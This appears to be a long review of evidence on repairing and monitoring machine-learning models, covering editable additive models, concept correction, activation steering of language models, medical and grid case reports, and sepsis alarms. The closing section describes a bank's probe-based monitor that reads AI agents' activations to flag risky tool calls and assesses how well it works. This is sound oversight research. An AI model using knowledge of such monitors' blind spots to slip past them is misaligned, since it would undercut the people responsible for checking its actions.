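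*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) is a tool for editing such curves. The user can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it or delete its effect. The tool shows how the edit changes the model's accuracy and which kinds of patients it affects. It also keeps a history, so the user can undo an edit or record the reason for it. As with the bars in EluciDebug, the curve is the model's actual rule, so the edit changes the score by exactly the amount shown.

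*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how a physician and three researchers used the tool to delete the asthma effect from the pneumonia model. If asthma lowers the log-odds of death by 0.4, the original model would predict a 6.9% risk for an asthmatic patient whose other features imply 10%. The edited model would predict 10%. The team considered the edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk.

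Past records are a poor test of this repair. Patients with asthma died less often in the records, so the edited model's predictions of their risk will tend to look too high, and its measured accuracy may fall. But an admission decision depends on what would happen to these patients without the extra care, which the records don't show. The repair relies instead on the physician's knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. Checking the physician's judgment would take an experiment or a careful causal analysis.

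The team also edited the curve for age. The predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. This might reflect the small number of such patients, or people who live that long might be unusually robust. The physician worried that very old patients would miss care they needed, so the team raised their risk to that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. Those patients came from the training data, so the loss of accuracy on new patients could be different.

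### Removing a true signal

An odd-looking curve may reflect a real pattern. In the same study, the team edited a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in children. As the breathing rate rose above normal, the predicted risk went up and down, although a doctor would expect it only to increase. The team considered two ways to smooth the curve. For example, if four neighbouring points have heights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, drawing a straight line between the ends gives 0.2, 0.33, 0.47 and 0.6. Finding the closest curve that never falls gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which leaves a flat stretch in the middle.

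The physician wanted to keep the flat stretch. Moderately fast breathing is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, a lung infection, and these children rarely need treatment for sepsis. A straight line would have raised some of their risk scores unnecessarily. A developer without medical training could easily have chosen the straight line because it looks tidier.

Seven data scientists later tried the tool on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model scored applicants with very little debt relative to their income slightly lower than those with a bit more, and one suggested task was to raise the lower scores. Five of the seven thought the model was right, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want", and another preferred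 to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern.

Physicians in Münster used a blunter method, removing whole curves. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) trained an additive model on 15,589 intensive-care stays to predict which patients would return or die within three days of discharge. Two senior physicians and the developer agreed on reasons for excluding a curve, then inspected the curves one at a time. The performance score was higher when the model ranked readmitted patients nearer the top, and a random ranking would score about 0.06. A version with 80 curves scored 0.130 before the inspection, and the final model scored 0.119. Both figures have a margin of about 0.02, so the inspection reduced performance little, if at all.

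The final model also did about as well as gradient boosting, which scored 0.123 and is a standard method that produces unreadable models. A readable model is therefore a reasonable choice for this task. Removing the curves did not raise the score, so the result doesn't show that it corrected any predictions. As with asthma, the benefit would have to come from avoiding harm that past records do not reveal.

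### Correcting a concept

Editing a curve changes the model for everyone. In a concept bottleneck model, a doctor can instead correct what the model believes about one patient. Suppose the invented alarm computes its risk score from three concepts:

$$\text{risk} = 0.05 + 0.45\,c_{\text{kidney}} + 0.25\,c_{\text{pressure}} + 0.15\,c_{\text{breathing}}$$

Each $c$ is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the patient has one of three conditions: acute kidney injury, low blood pressure or fast breathing. For one dialysis patient the estimates are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. The risk is therefore 0.565, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the alarm sounds. The doctor knows that this patient's high creatinine is normal for someone on dialysis and sets the estimate for acute kidney injury to 0. The risk falls to 0.16 and the alarm stops.

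Now suppose the list of concepts leaves out infection. During training, the network may have learned to raise its kidney estimate when it detects signs of infection, because this improved its answers. If this leakage is why the patient's estimate was high, the doctor's correction is still medically accurate, and the risk still falls to 0.16. But the alarm no longer sounds for a patient with a dangerous infection.

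Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a 2020 result in which correcting concepts significantly improved a model that graded arthritis in knee X-rays. They add that the method depends on concepts that experts have chosen for the task, which don't transfer easily to other tasks or sometimes even to other datasets. A correction, like an override, repairs only one output unless the developer collects the corrections and retrains the model on them.

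### Four attempts to repair a language model

Language models are much harder to edit, but probes suggest that their activations often contain information missing from their answers. If so, a developer might be able to get the model to use that information in its answers. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability without actionability*, using 400 short notes and messages about patients. Physicians judged that 144 described a hazard requiring action, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that the other 256 were benign. A language model read each case and recommended what to do. A program then counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "urgent care".

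Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model from 2024, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), but a probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues call this difference a "knowledge-action gap". Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of 33,732 medical concepts, detected 51 of the hazards (35%).

They tried to close the gap in four ways. In Steerling, they replaced the values of 20 concepts associated with the type of hazard. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and fixed the 20 features most associated with hazards at the average level found in detected cases. The other two methods, which they call activation patching and truthfulness steering, both shift Qwen's activations $h$ towards those of detected cases:

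$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{\bar h_{\text{detected}} - \bar h_{\text{missed}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{detected}} - \bar h_{\text{missed}} \rVert}$$

The bars denote averages over cases, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Both methods apply the same formula at neighbouring layers, 22 and 23, so the study in effect compares three approaches.

| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards broken |
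|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, best of the main settings | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts, same setting | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Truthfulness steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
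| Truthfulness steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Changing the concepts did more harm than good, and changing random concepts had a similar effect. The setting in the table switched the hazard concepts *off*, which should not have helped the model notice hazards. Almost all the concept values were already close to zero, and they barely differed between detected and missed hazards. Steerling evidently carries most of the information it uses outside its concepts, so a doctor who corrected them would be changing values that have little connection to the answer.

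The strongest truthfulness steering raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, but left three quarters of the previously missed hazards undetected. At strength 5, steering in a random direction caused more misses than it corrected, so the chosen direction probably carried some useful information.

### How far the triage result goes

The 53-point gap between 98.2% and 45% is between two different measures. The 98.2% is an AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the 45% is the share of hazards that Qwen detected. The gap in accuracy is still large, with the probe right on about 96% of all 400 cases and Qwen on about 70%.

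Some of it comes from the program that read the replies. It missed third-person recommendations, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, leaving 39 missed hazards instead of 79. About half of the errors steering was meant to fix were therefore not errors. Basu and colleagues argue that the missed phrases affect steered and unsteered replies equally and so don't bias the comparison. But a steered reply that only changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor" would count as a fix. They also calculated the steering direction from these mislabelled cases, so it may partly represent a way of phrasing advice.

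The probe may have had an easier task than recognising danger. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases but only 68 of the 256 benign ones. The rest were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. A probe that detected only where a case came from would have an AUROC of

$$0.5 + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144} - \frac{68}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

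Basu and colleagues do not report the probe's performance within each source. Their probe scored 0.96 at the first layer they tested, where the model has barely begun to process the text, so much of the signal may come from word choice. They did not compare the probe with a simple classifier that uses the words directly.

The source of a case can't explain the whole result, however. The probe's accuracy of 96.25% means that it misclassified 15 cases, whereas a probe that went by source alone would misclassify 80. Even if all 15 errors were among the physician's 200 cases, the probe classified 92.5% of those correctly, so it must have found some difference between hazardous and benign cases by the same writer. The overall accuracy doesn't show whether the probe could detect hazards in the real messages, because they included only 12 and it could have missed them all without making more than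 15 errors.

The failure of the sparse autoencoder is weak evidence about the method in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on 62,662 activations from the same 400 cases, which is very little data. On average, 1,455 of its features were active at once, so it hardly separated the activations into distinct parts. Oddly, no output changed status, even with random features or at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but a software fault that kept the edit from taking effect would give the same result, and they describe no check for this.

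The table also omits benign cases that steering turned into false alarms, though it does count detected hazards that steering caused to be missed. Qwen originally handled 216 of the benign cases correctly. If the strongest steering turned 7% of those into false alarms, it would add 15 errors, matching its gain of 15 detected hazards. Steering is also hard to compare with a simpler fix. Basu and colleagues tested a prompt that asked Steerling to watch for signs of urgency, but they report the result only in a chart.

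The study is good evidence that a probe's high score does not guarantee a repair. But two small models and three approaches are too few to establish the broader claim in its title, that mechanistic methods "cannot correct" language model errors. The gap may also be smaller in stronger models. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested recent models on cancer cases and compared their written reasoning with their decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the decision left it out. This measures a different gap, since a model's written reasoning may omit information that a probe could find.

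Basu and colleagues suggest a more promising use for their probe, flagging cases for a person to review. For this, the probe only has to identify dangerous cases correctly, and a hospital could test that on its own messages before relying on the probe.

### A web agent that invents buttons

Steering worked much better in a study of agents that use websites. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested the same small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on a slightly different task. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of the actions available on a web page. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% weren't on the list. When asked to find a used Tesla, for example, it tried to type into a search box that the page did not offer. It seems to have chosen a plausible strategy without checking whether the page allowed it.

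A probe could predict these invented actions before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering at that point fixed at most 41.5% of them. Steering worked best along the direction of a later probe, taken just before the model named a page element. This fixed 85.4% of invented actions and broke 7.0% of valid ones.

These percentages come from a small sample. Aghzal and colleagues don't state how many invented actions they steered, but the published rates are consistent with 35 fixed out of 41. The true fix rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 93%.

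The repair also depended on how the page was described. When Aghzal and colleagues presented the available actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, the same steering fixed only 58.1%, while the break rate stayed at 7.0%. The direction apparently captured something about the format as well as the fault. Lee and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. A hospital that changed the layout of its patient records could weaken a repair in the same way without noticing.

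Steering worked even though no one had found the cause. Aghzal and colleagues also tried strengthening and weakening individual parts of the network that seemed involved. The best combination fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. They conclude that the computation is spread over many components, with no single faulty part to repair.

A "fix" in this study means only that the new action is on the list. The agent might still click the wrong link, and the experiment did not measure whether it completed more tasks. A simple program can also compare each action with the list and prompt the model again if there is no match. This check would catch every invented action and leave the valid ones alone, so steering would be worth using only if it were faster or led to better choices. Aghzal and colleagues did not compare steering with this check, because they were mainly interested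 in what the methods could explain.

Reasoning faults are harder to catch with a simple check, and steering has worked less well on them. *ChainSearch* (2026) steered a model towards correct reasoning on 512 problems that required several steps of arithmetic. Some answers improved and others got worse, with no consistent gain. Steering at more points in the reasoning changed more answers, but mainly for the worse.

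### When errors are rare

Invented actions made up about a third of the web agent's output. A model that people already rely on should make far fewer errors, and this changes the value of a repair. If a model makes $E$ errors in $N$ outputs, and a repair with fix rate $f$ and break rate $b$ applies to every output, the number of right outputs changes by

$$fE - b(N - E)$$

Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 actions. Steering every action at the best strength would fix about 17 errors and break about 69 of the 980 valid actions, leaving about 72 errors instead of 20. The table gives the formula's result for each strength that Aghzal and colleagues tried.

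| Steering strength | Fix rate | Break rate | Change per 1,000 actions with 326 errors | Change per 1,000 actions with 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | +143 | +9 |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | +226 | −15 |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | +231 | −52 |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | −44 | −286 |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% | −653 | −950 |

The strength that works best for the agent in the study is harmful for the more reliable agent. The weakest setting looks safe for both because it broke no valid actions, but that result probably comes from only 129 valid actions, so the true break rate could be nearly 3%. At that rate, it would break about 28 of 980 actions, which would more than cancel the 9 fixes.

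Setting the formula to zero gives the share of errors at which the repair breaks even:

$$\frac{E}{N} = \frac{b}{f+b} = \frac{0.070}{0.854 + 0.070} \approx 7.6\%$$

This is why finding a failure region can help even when nobody knows its cause. Suppose a developer could repair the invented hospital alarm at the same rates. The alarm's overall error rate is 8%, just above the break-even point, so changing every output would add only about 39 correct outputs per 10,000. For the 400 dialysis patients, where 35% of outputs are wrong, the repair would fix about 120 outputs and break about 18, a net gain of roughly 101. For everyone else, it would break about 62 more outputs than it fixed. The developer should apply it only to dialysis patients.

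A probe could instead select which outputs to change, but it would have to be accurate. If its scores for errors and valid actions follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 that catches half of the errors would also flag about 12% of the valid actions. In the example with 20 errors, it would flag 10 errors and about 115 valid actions. Steering those would fix between 8 and 9 errors and break about 8 valid actions, so there would be almost no net gain. This assumes that flagged actions respond to steering like the others, but valid actions that resemble errors may well be easier to break.

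### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants a language model to behave differently would normally start by changing the prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough recent comparison of prompting and steering in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They used 23 methods to make two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family express a given concept in their answers, then measured side effects, including losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety. No form of steering on either model produced more of the desired behaviour than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall.

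These are some of the results for the smaller model. Another language model gave each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how relevant it was to the user's request.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance in English | Loss of relevance in four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that a language model wrote for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
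| Fixed prompt with the concept filled in | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR, the strongest steering method here | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The method in the last row, like the truthfulness steering in the triage study, uses the difference between two average activations. It is among the weakest in the comparison. Methods that learned their intervention through training generally did better, and Basu and colleagues might have fixed more hazards with one of those. The table also shows how much the wording of a prompt matters. Because a poor prompt is easy to beat, a study that reports beating "prompting" should include the prompt it used.

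In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) observed that steering still struggled to outperform prompting, and they trained a steering method, A-PSR, to imitate what a prompt does to the activations. A-PSR has a stronger effect than a prompt and, unlike a prompt, lets the developer adjust its strength. It could be useful where the desired behaviour matters more than the side effects, but that is seldom true of a model in a hospital.

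How well steering compares with prompting also depends on how specific the change is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) likewise found prompting better overall, but steering could match or beat it when the goal was broad, and fell behind as goals became more detailed. A goal such as "Do not treat high creatinine as acute kidney failure in patients on dialysis" is detailed and easy to write in a prompt.

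All three studies tested ways of getting models to adopt a concept or a style of behaviour, not ways of correcting their mistakes. A prompt can't supply an ability that the model lacks, and fine-tuning might. Given the evidence, people who propose steering should still have to show that it works better than a prompt, since a prompt takes less work, anyone can read it, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

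Steering may be more useful as an aid to training. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) added steering directions to a model's activations while they trained it. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning and on distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, by up to 12%. They also identified three conditions under which the method failed. The method is close to Basu and colleagues' recommendation to change a model's weights during training instead of adjusting its activations afterwards.

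### Repairing the data

If a fault comes from the training data, the developer can correct the data and retrain the model. When the labels are wrong, as they may be for the invented hospital's dialysis transfers, correcting the data means relabelling it.

Finding wrong labels one at a time is slow, and many may share a cause. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that traces a bad prediction back to the code that prepared the data. The tool first identifies the training records that most influenced the prediction, using influence functions or a similar method. It then follows each record back through a graph of every step that created or changed it, down to single values. The developer can inspect and correct the step that introduced the fault, then check the result.

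In the invented hospital, the developer might trace a false alarm about a dialysis patient to 30 influential records, all labelled as deteriorations. The records' history might show that a script had merged the code for "moved to dialysis unit" with the code for "moved to intensive care". Correcting the script would relabel every affected record at once, including those nobody had looked at. Influence scores are only estimates, so the developer would still have to retrain the alarm and count the outputs that the correction fixed and broke. Lazzaro and colleagues present *PROXAI* as a demonstration of this workflow and do not claim a particular fix rate.

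When the data contain too few cases of one kind, the remedy is to collect more of them, as the tests of CB-SLICE suggested for blond men and handwritten digits. A fair test would compare this with adding the same number of randomly chosen cases, because more data of any kind may help. It would also count errors on other kinds of cases, since a model trained on many more dialysis patients may start to make predictions for other patients as if they were on dialysis.

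People can also correct which parts of an image a model relies on. In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested this with 12 people who build image models. The researchers trained a classifier to label people in photographs as male or female, and planted a fault by adding a green star to a third of the male training images. The classifier learned to associate the star with men. Its accuracy was 47.6% on test images in which every woman had a star and no man did.

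The participants looked at heatmaps of the classifier's attention and marked the areas it should have used. This took them about 25 minutes on average. Sun and colleagues then trained the classifier further, penalising it both for wrong answers and for attending to the wrong areas. Average accuracy rose by about 35 points to 82.95%, but further training without human corrections had already raised it to 79.0%, so the participants' work accounted for about 4 of those points.

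The corrections had a larger effect on the model's attention, which seemed reasonable in 51.8% of images at first, 79.4% after ordinary training and 89.6% with the corrections. This could make the model more reliable on new kinds of images, but the test could not show that. The star appeared on every woman and no man, so a classifier that had only reversed its mistake and learned that a star means "female" would have scored 100%. A useful repair would have to at least match the original classifier's 74% accuracy on photographs without stars.

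## Reports from systems in operation

Hospitals and grid operators use a model for years, while their patients, the weather and the model itself change, but an experiment on a repair ends once the researchers have measured its effect. Most evidence from these settings comes from case reports, in which an organisation or its research partners describe one system. A case report can show that a failure happens under working conditions and how somebody found it. It usually can't show what staff would have decided without the interpretability tool, because it has no comparison group. Case reports also reveal little about how often such tools succeed, because organisations choose what to publish.

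Some case reports describe what a tool does for operators even though no operator has used it. The cases below are a forecast of electricity demand, a sepsis alarm and a monitor for AI agents at a bank.

| System | Status | Who acted on it | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast for MISO | Built on operational records | Nobody | Forecast errors |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | In use at hundreds of US hospitals | Clinicians | Scores against patient records |
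| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | In use at hundreds of US hospitals | Clinicians | Scores against patient records |
| The same version at Mass General Brigham | Silent trial | Nobody, as clinicians did not see the scores | Scores against three definitions of sepsis |
| Barclays agent monitor | Research setup | Nobody | Accuracy on public datasets |

### Forecasting demand for a US grid operator

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) manages the transmission grid and wholesale electricity market for about 42 million people in 15 US states. Generation must match demand at all times, so grid operators forecast demand for each hour of the next day to decide which power stations will run. Control room staff then adjust the model's forecast for anything it doesn't account for, sometimes under severe time pressure.

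Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, built a new forecasting model on MISO's records from January 2018 to September 2021. Two of them worked for MISO. They argue that a model must meet three requirements for an operator to decide confidently whether to adjust its forecast. It must be simple enough to understand intuitively, show how much each input contributes in the situation at hand, and give a range of likely values that is wider when demand is harder to predict. Korean weather forecasters asked for similar things.

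Their model is a generalized additive model with five components:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{trend} + \text{season} + \text{holidays} + \text{recent load} + \text{temperature}$$

The trend is a series of straight lines that follows slow changes in demand. The seasonal component repeats daily, weekly and yearly, and each holiday adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A small neural network estimates the effect of the last 15 days of demand, and another estimates the effect of the temperature forecast.

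An operator can see how much each component adds to the forecast, even the recent-load network, which takes 360 hourly values as input and so can't be read as a curve. In one June week, a chart showed that the model had lowered Saturday's forecast because Friday's demand had been lower than expected. An operator who knew that a factory had closed for Friday only could reverse that one effect.

Triebe and colleagues trained the additive model on data from 2018 to 2020 and tested it on the first nine months of 2021. Its average percentage error across MISO's 37 utility areas was 4.21%, compared with 5.53% for XGBoost, a widely used but much less readable method, and 9.46% for repeating the demand from 48 hours earlier. But when the researchers divided each area's error by the error from repeating past demand, the additive model scored 0.58 and XGBoost 0.59. Most of the improvement over XGBoost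 came from areas with large errors, so a typical area may gain little. The more readable model was still at least as accurate as XGBoost. The comparison did not include the forecasts that MISO was using.

### Tracing a regional error to its nodes

For one anonymous utility area, the researchers also had records for every *node*, a point such as a substation where the grid supplies a local network. There were more than 100. They forecast each node separately and added up the results, so the regional error is the sum of the node errors:

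$$e_{\text{region}} = \sum_i e_i$$

The figures below are invented, but they follow a pattern that Triebe and colleagues found in one summer week. Errors are in megawatts (MW), and a positive error means the forecast was too high.

| Hour | Node A | Node B | Node D | All other nodes | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 4 pm | +9 | +5 | +8 | +6 | +28 |
| Friday, noon | +9 | +6 | −14 | +1 | +2 |

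On Thursday, the errors at the nodes are all in the same direction, so they add up. On Friday, the regional forecast looks excellent, but only because node D's error cancels the others. If the forecast for node D had been 14 MW too high instead of too low, the regional forecast would have been off by 30 MW. The equipment at node D also had to carry 14 MW more than planned, which the regional figure doesn't show.

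The researchers used the hours with the largest regional errors to decide which nodes deserve an operator's attention. For each node, they compared the average error in those hours with the average size of the error, ignoring its direction. If the two are equal, the node's errors always pushed the regional forecast further off. Nodes A and B came close to this and were otherwise fairly easy to forecast, so Triebe and colleagues would look at them first. Node D had large errors at all times, but they did not reliably coincide with regional ones. The pattern still needs checking on new data, because the researchers looked for the nodes responsible in the same hours they had picked as the worst. The method also shows where an error arises but not why, so Node D's errors might come from many solar panels, an unpredictable factory or a faulty meter.

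Adding up the nodes made the regional forecast slightly more accurate:

| Method | Average error for the region (MW) | Average error per node (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the region, then divide it by each node's historical share | 13.09 | 7.79 |
| One model for all nodes, added up | 12.75 | 0.38 |
| Three models for three groups of nodes, added up | 11.92 | 0.39 |

The 7.79 MW error is hard to believe. The largest node averages 37 MW and five nodes account for 45% of the region's demand, so the whole region averages at most about 411 MW, or about 4 MW for each of its more than 100 nodes. Forecasting zero everywhere would give an average error of about 4 MW per node. On the paper's scaled measure, dividing up the regional forecast gives 2.4 times the error of forecasting the nodes directly, which is more plausible than 20 times. The direct forecasts were a modest 14% better than repeating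 earlier demand.

### After a hurricane

Suppose a hurricane disconnects part of the region. The operator has to lower the forecast by the amount that the disconnected nodes would have used. With a forecast for each node, the operator can give every node a factor $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{adjusted forecast} = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\hat y_i$$

In a region with a forecast of 400 MW, two nodes with forecasts of 30 and 12 MW might be disconnected, and a third with a forecast of 8 MW might have lost half its customers. The factors for the three nodes would be 0, 0 and 0.5, and the adjusted forecast would be 400 − 30 − 12 − 4 = 354 MW. The operator could subtract the same 46 MW from another system's regional forecast. Triebe and colleagues say that operators currently have to estimate the reduction from historical shares.

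The factors need care in the following days because the model uses recent demand. It will soon start to lower its own forecast for a damaged node, and a factor of 0.5 would then count part of the outage twice. Triebe and colleagues suggest switching to corrections based on each node's observed errors once new measurements arrive.

No operator has tried any of this. According to the paper's abstract, operators will be able to make adjustments "with unprecedented confidence and accuracy", but the researchers measured neither operators' confidence nor the accuracy of their adjustments. The charts are static, and the researchers leave an interactive display for later. They also acknowledge that a purely additive model cannot learn interactions, such as hot weather raising demand more on a Tuesday than on a Sunday. The node forecasts show that errors cancel, but the system does not yet widen the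 region's uncertainty range to reflect this.

*Large Language Model-Empowered Interactive Load Forecasting* (Zuo, Qin and Wang, 2025) describes a system that lets users influence the forecast earlier, while the system is building the model. Users can tell its language-model agents in ordinary words, for example, that errors in the early evening matter most or that underestimating the load is worse than overestimating it. In tests on two real datasets, accuracy improved when users supplied "proper insight". These results don't show what happens when an operator's insight is wrong.

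### A sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases

Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Clinicians received an alert when the score was high.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, missing 67%. Only 12% of alerted patients had sepsis. Of the patients it caught, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. For the rest, the alert gave clinicians little information they had not already acted on. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

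Much of the difference came from the labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns partly to predict what clinicians have already noticed. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

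Interpretability does not appear to have helped find the failure. The first version was a logistic regression, one of the easiest kinds of model to interpret, and hospitals had used it for years before an outside team published these counts. Reading the model could have helped explain the failure, because antibiotics were among its inputs, and a doctor might have asked why an early warning should depend on a treatment that had already begun. But no one could have learned from the weights that the labels were unreliable.

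Epic's sepsis model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside validations in which the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that several of Epic's other models have also done worse in practice than the company reported.

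### What the second version achieved

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis and boosted decision trees, which are harder to interpret than a regression. Each hospital can also train it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had put the new one into use while the old one ran in the background. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one.

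| Result for version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second row shows why a hospital can't copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, perhaps far fewer. The last row shows a failure region that the other figures leave out. The model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, 70% of cases remained, so an alarm that catches 60% of those catches about 42% of all cases.

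Epic changed the labels, the type of model and the training data together, so the study cannot show which change helped. The study also was not designed to measure deaths. The alarm still sounds often. If a hospital counted only sepsis that began within 12 hours, it would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true one.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at Mass General Brigham before deciding whether to use it. The model scored patients for almost six months without showing clinicians the results. Its AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. The 0.89 fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before doctors first ordered a lactate test, a common early step when they suspect sepsis.

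Easy patients also raise the overall figure. In about two thirds of the visits, an emergency department sent the patient home, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted, the AUROC was 0.75, which is the more relevant figure for a ward nurse. The share of easy patients may also explain part of the difference between the four systems in the table, because MetroHealth had many very short visits.

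### Reading the internals of a bank's agents

In October 2026, *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) described a "research setup" at the British bank that monitors agents through their internals. The description matches a method that Tatsat and Shater, who work in Barclays' quantitative analytics group, had published in May in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). In an earlier paper, also called *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), they had tried related techniques on financial tasks such as judging the sentiment of news.

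At each step, an agent either answers directly or calls a tool, such as a program that fetches market data or places a trade. Before each step, the monitor reads the model's activations and splits them into features with a sparse autoencoder. One probe then estimates whether the step needs a tool, and another estimates whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. The bank's software could use these estimates to let the agent continue, send the step to a person for review, or block the step.

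Tatsat and Shater tested this on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, with a public dataset from NVIDIA. The first probe was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. When they replayed 760 tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 343 steps that needed one, and the probe gave a warning on about 258 of these. In the main test, the probe also wrongly signalled a need for a tool on 225 of 966 steps. If such errors are spread evenly, about 208 would fall on steps where the agent had rightly called no tool, so roughly 55% of the warnings would be correct. A person could work with that rate if warnings are quick to check.

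The second probe was right about 90.3% of GPT-OSS's tool calls, but 88.8% of those calls were low risk, so a program that always answered "low" would be right almost as often. The probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls. Tatsat and Shater used lists of keywords to decide which calls counted as high risk, such as calls that log in to an account or send a message. A bank could apply the same lists to each call the agent proposes before the software runs it. To improve on the lists, the probe would need to find risks that they miss, and labels based on the same keywords can't test whether it does.

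Probes on the raw activations were more accurate on this data than probes on the sparse features. Tatsat and Shater prefer the features because an auditor can see which ones triggered a warning. Some are informative, such as "usernames, passwords, authentication", but others would explain little, such as "punctuation, numbers, list sequences", one of the strongest signals that Gemma needed a tool. Removing the top features changed the probe's output in some cases, but the researchers did not test whether it changed what the agent did.

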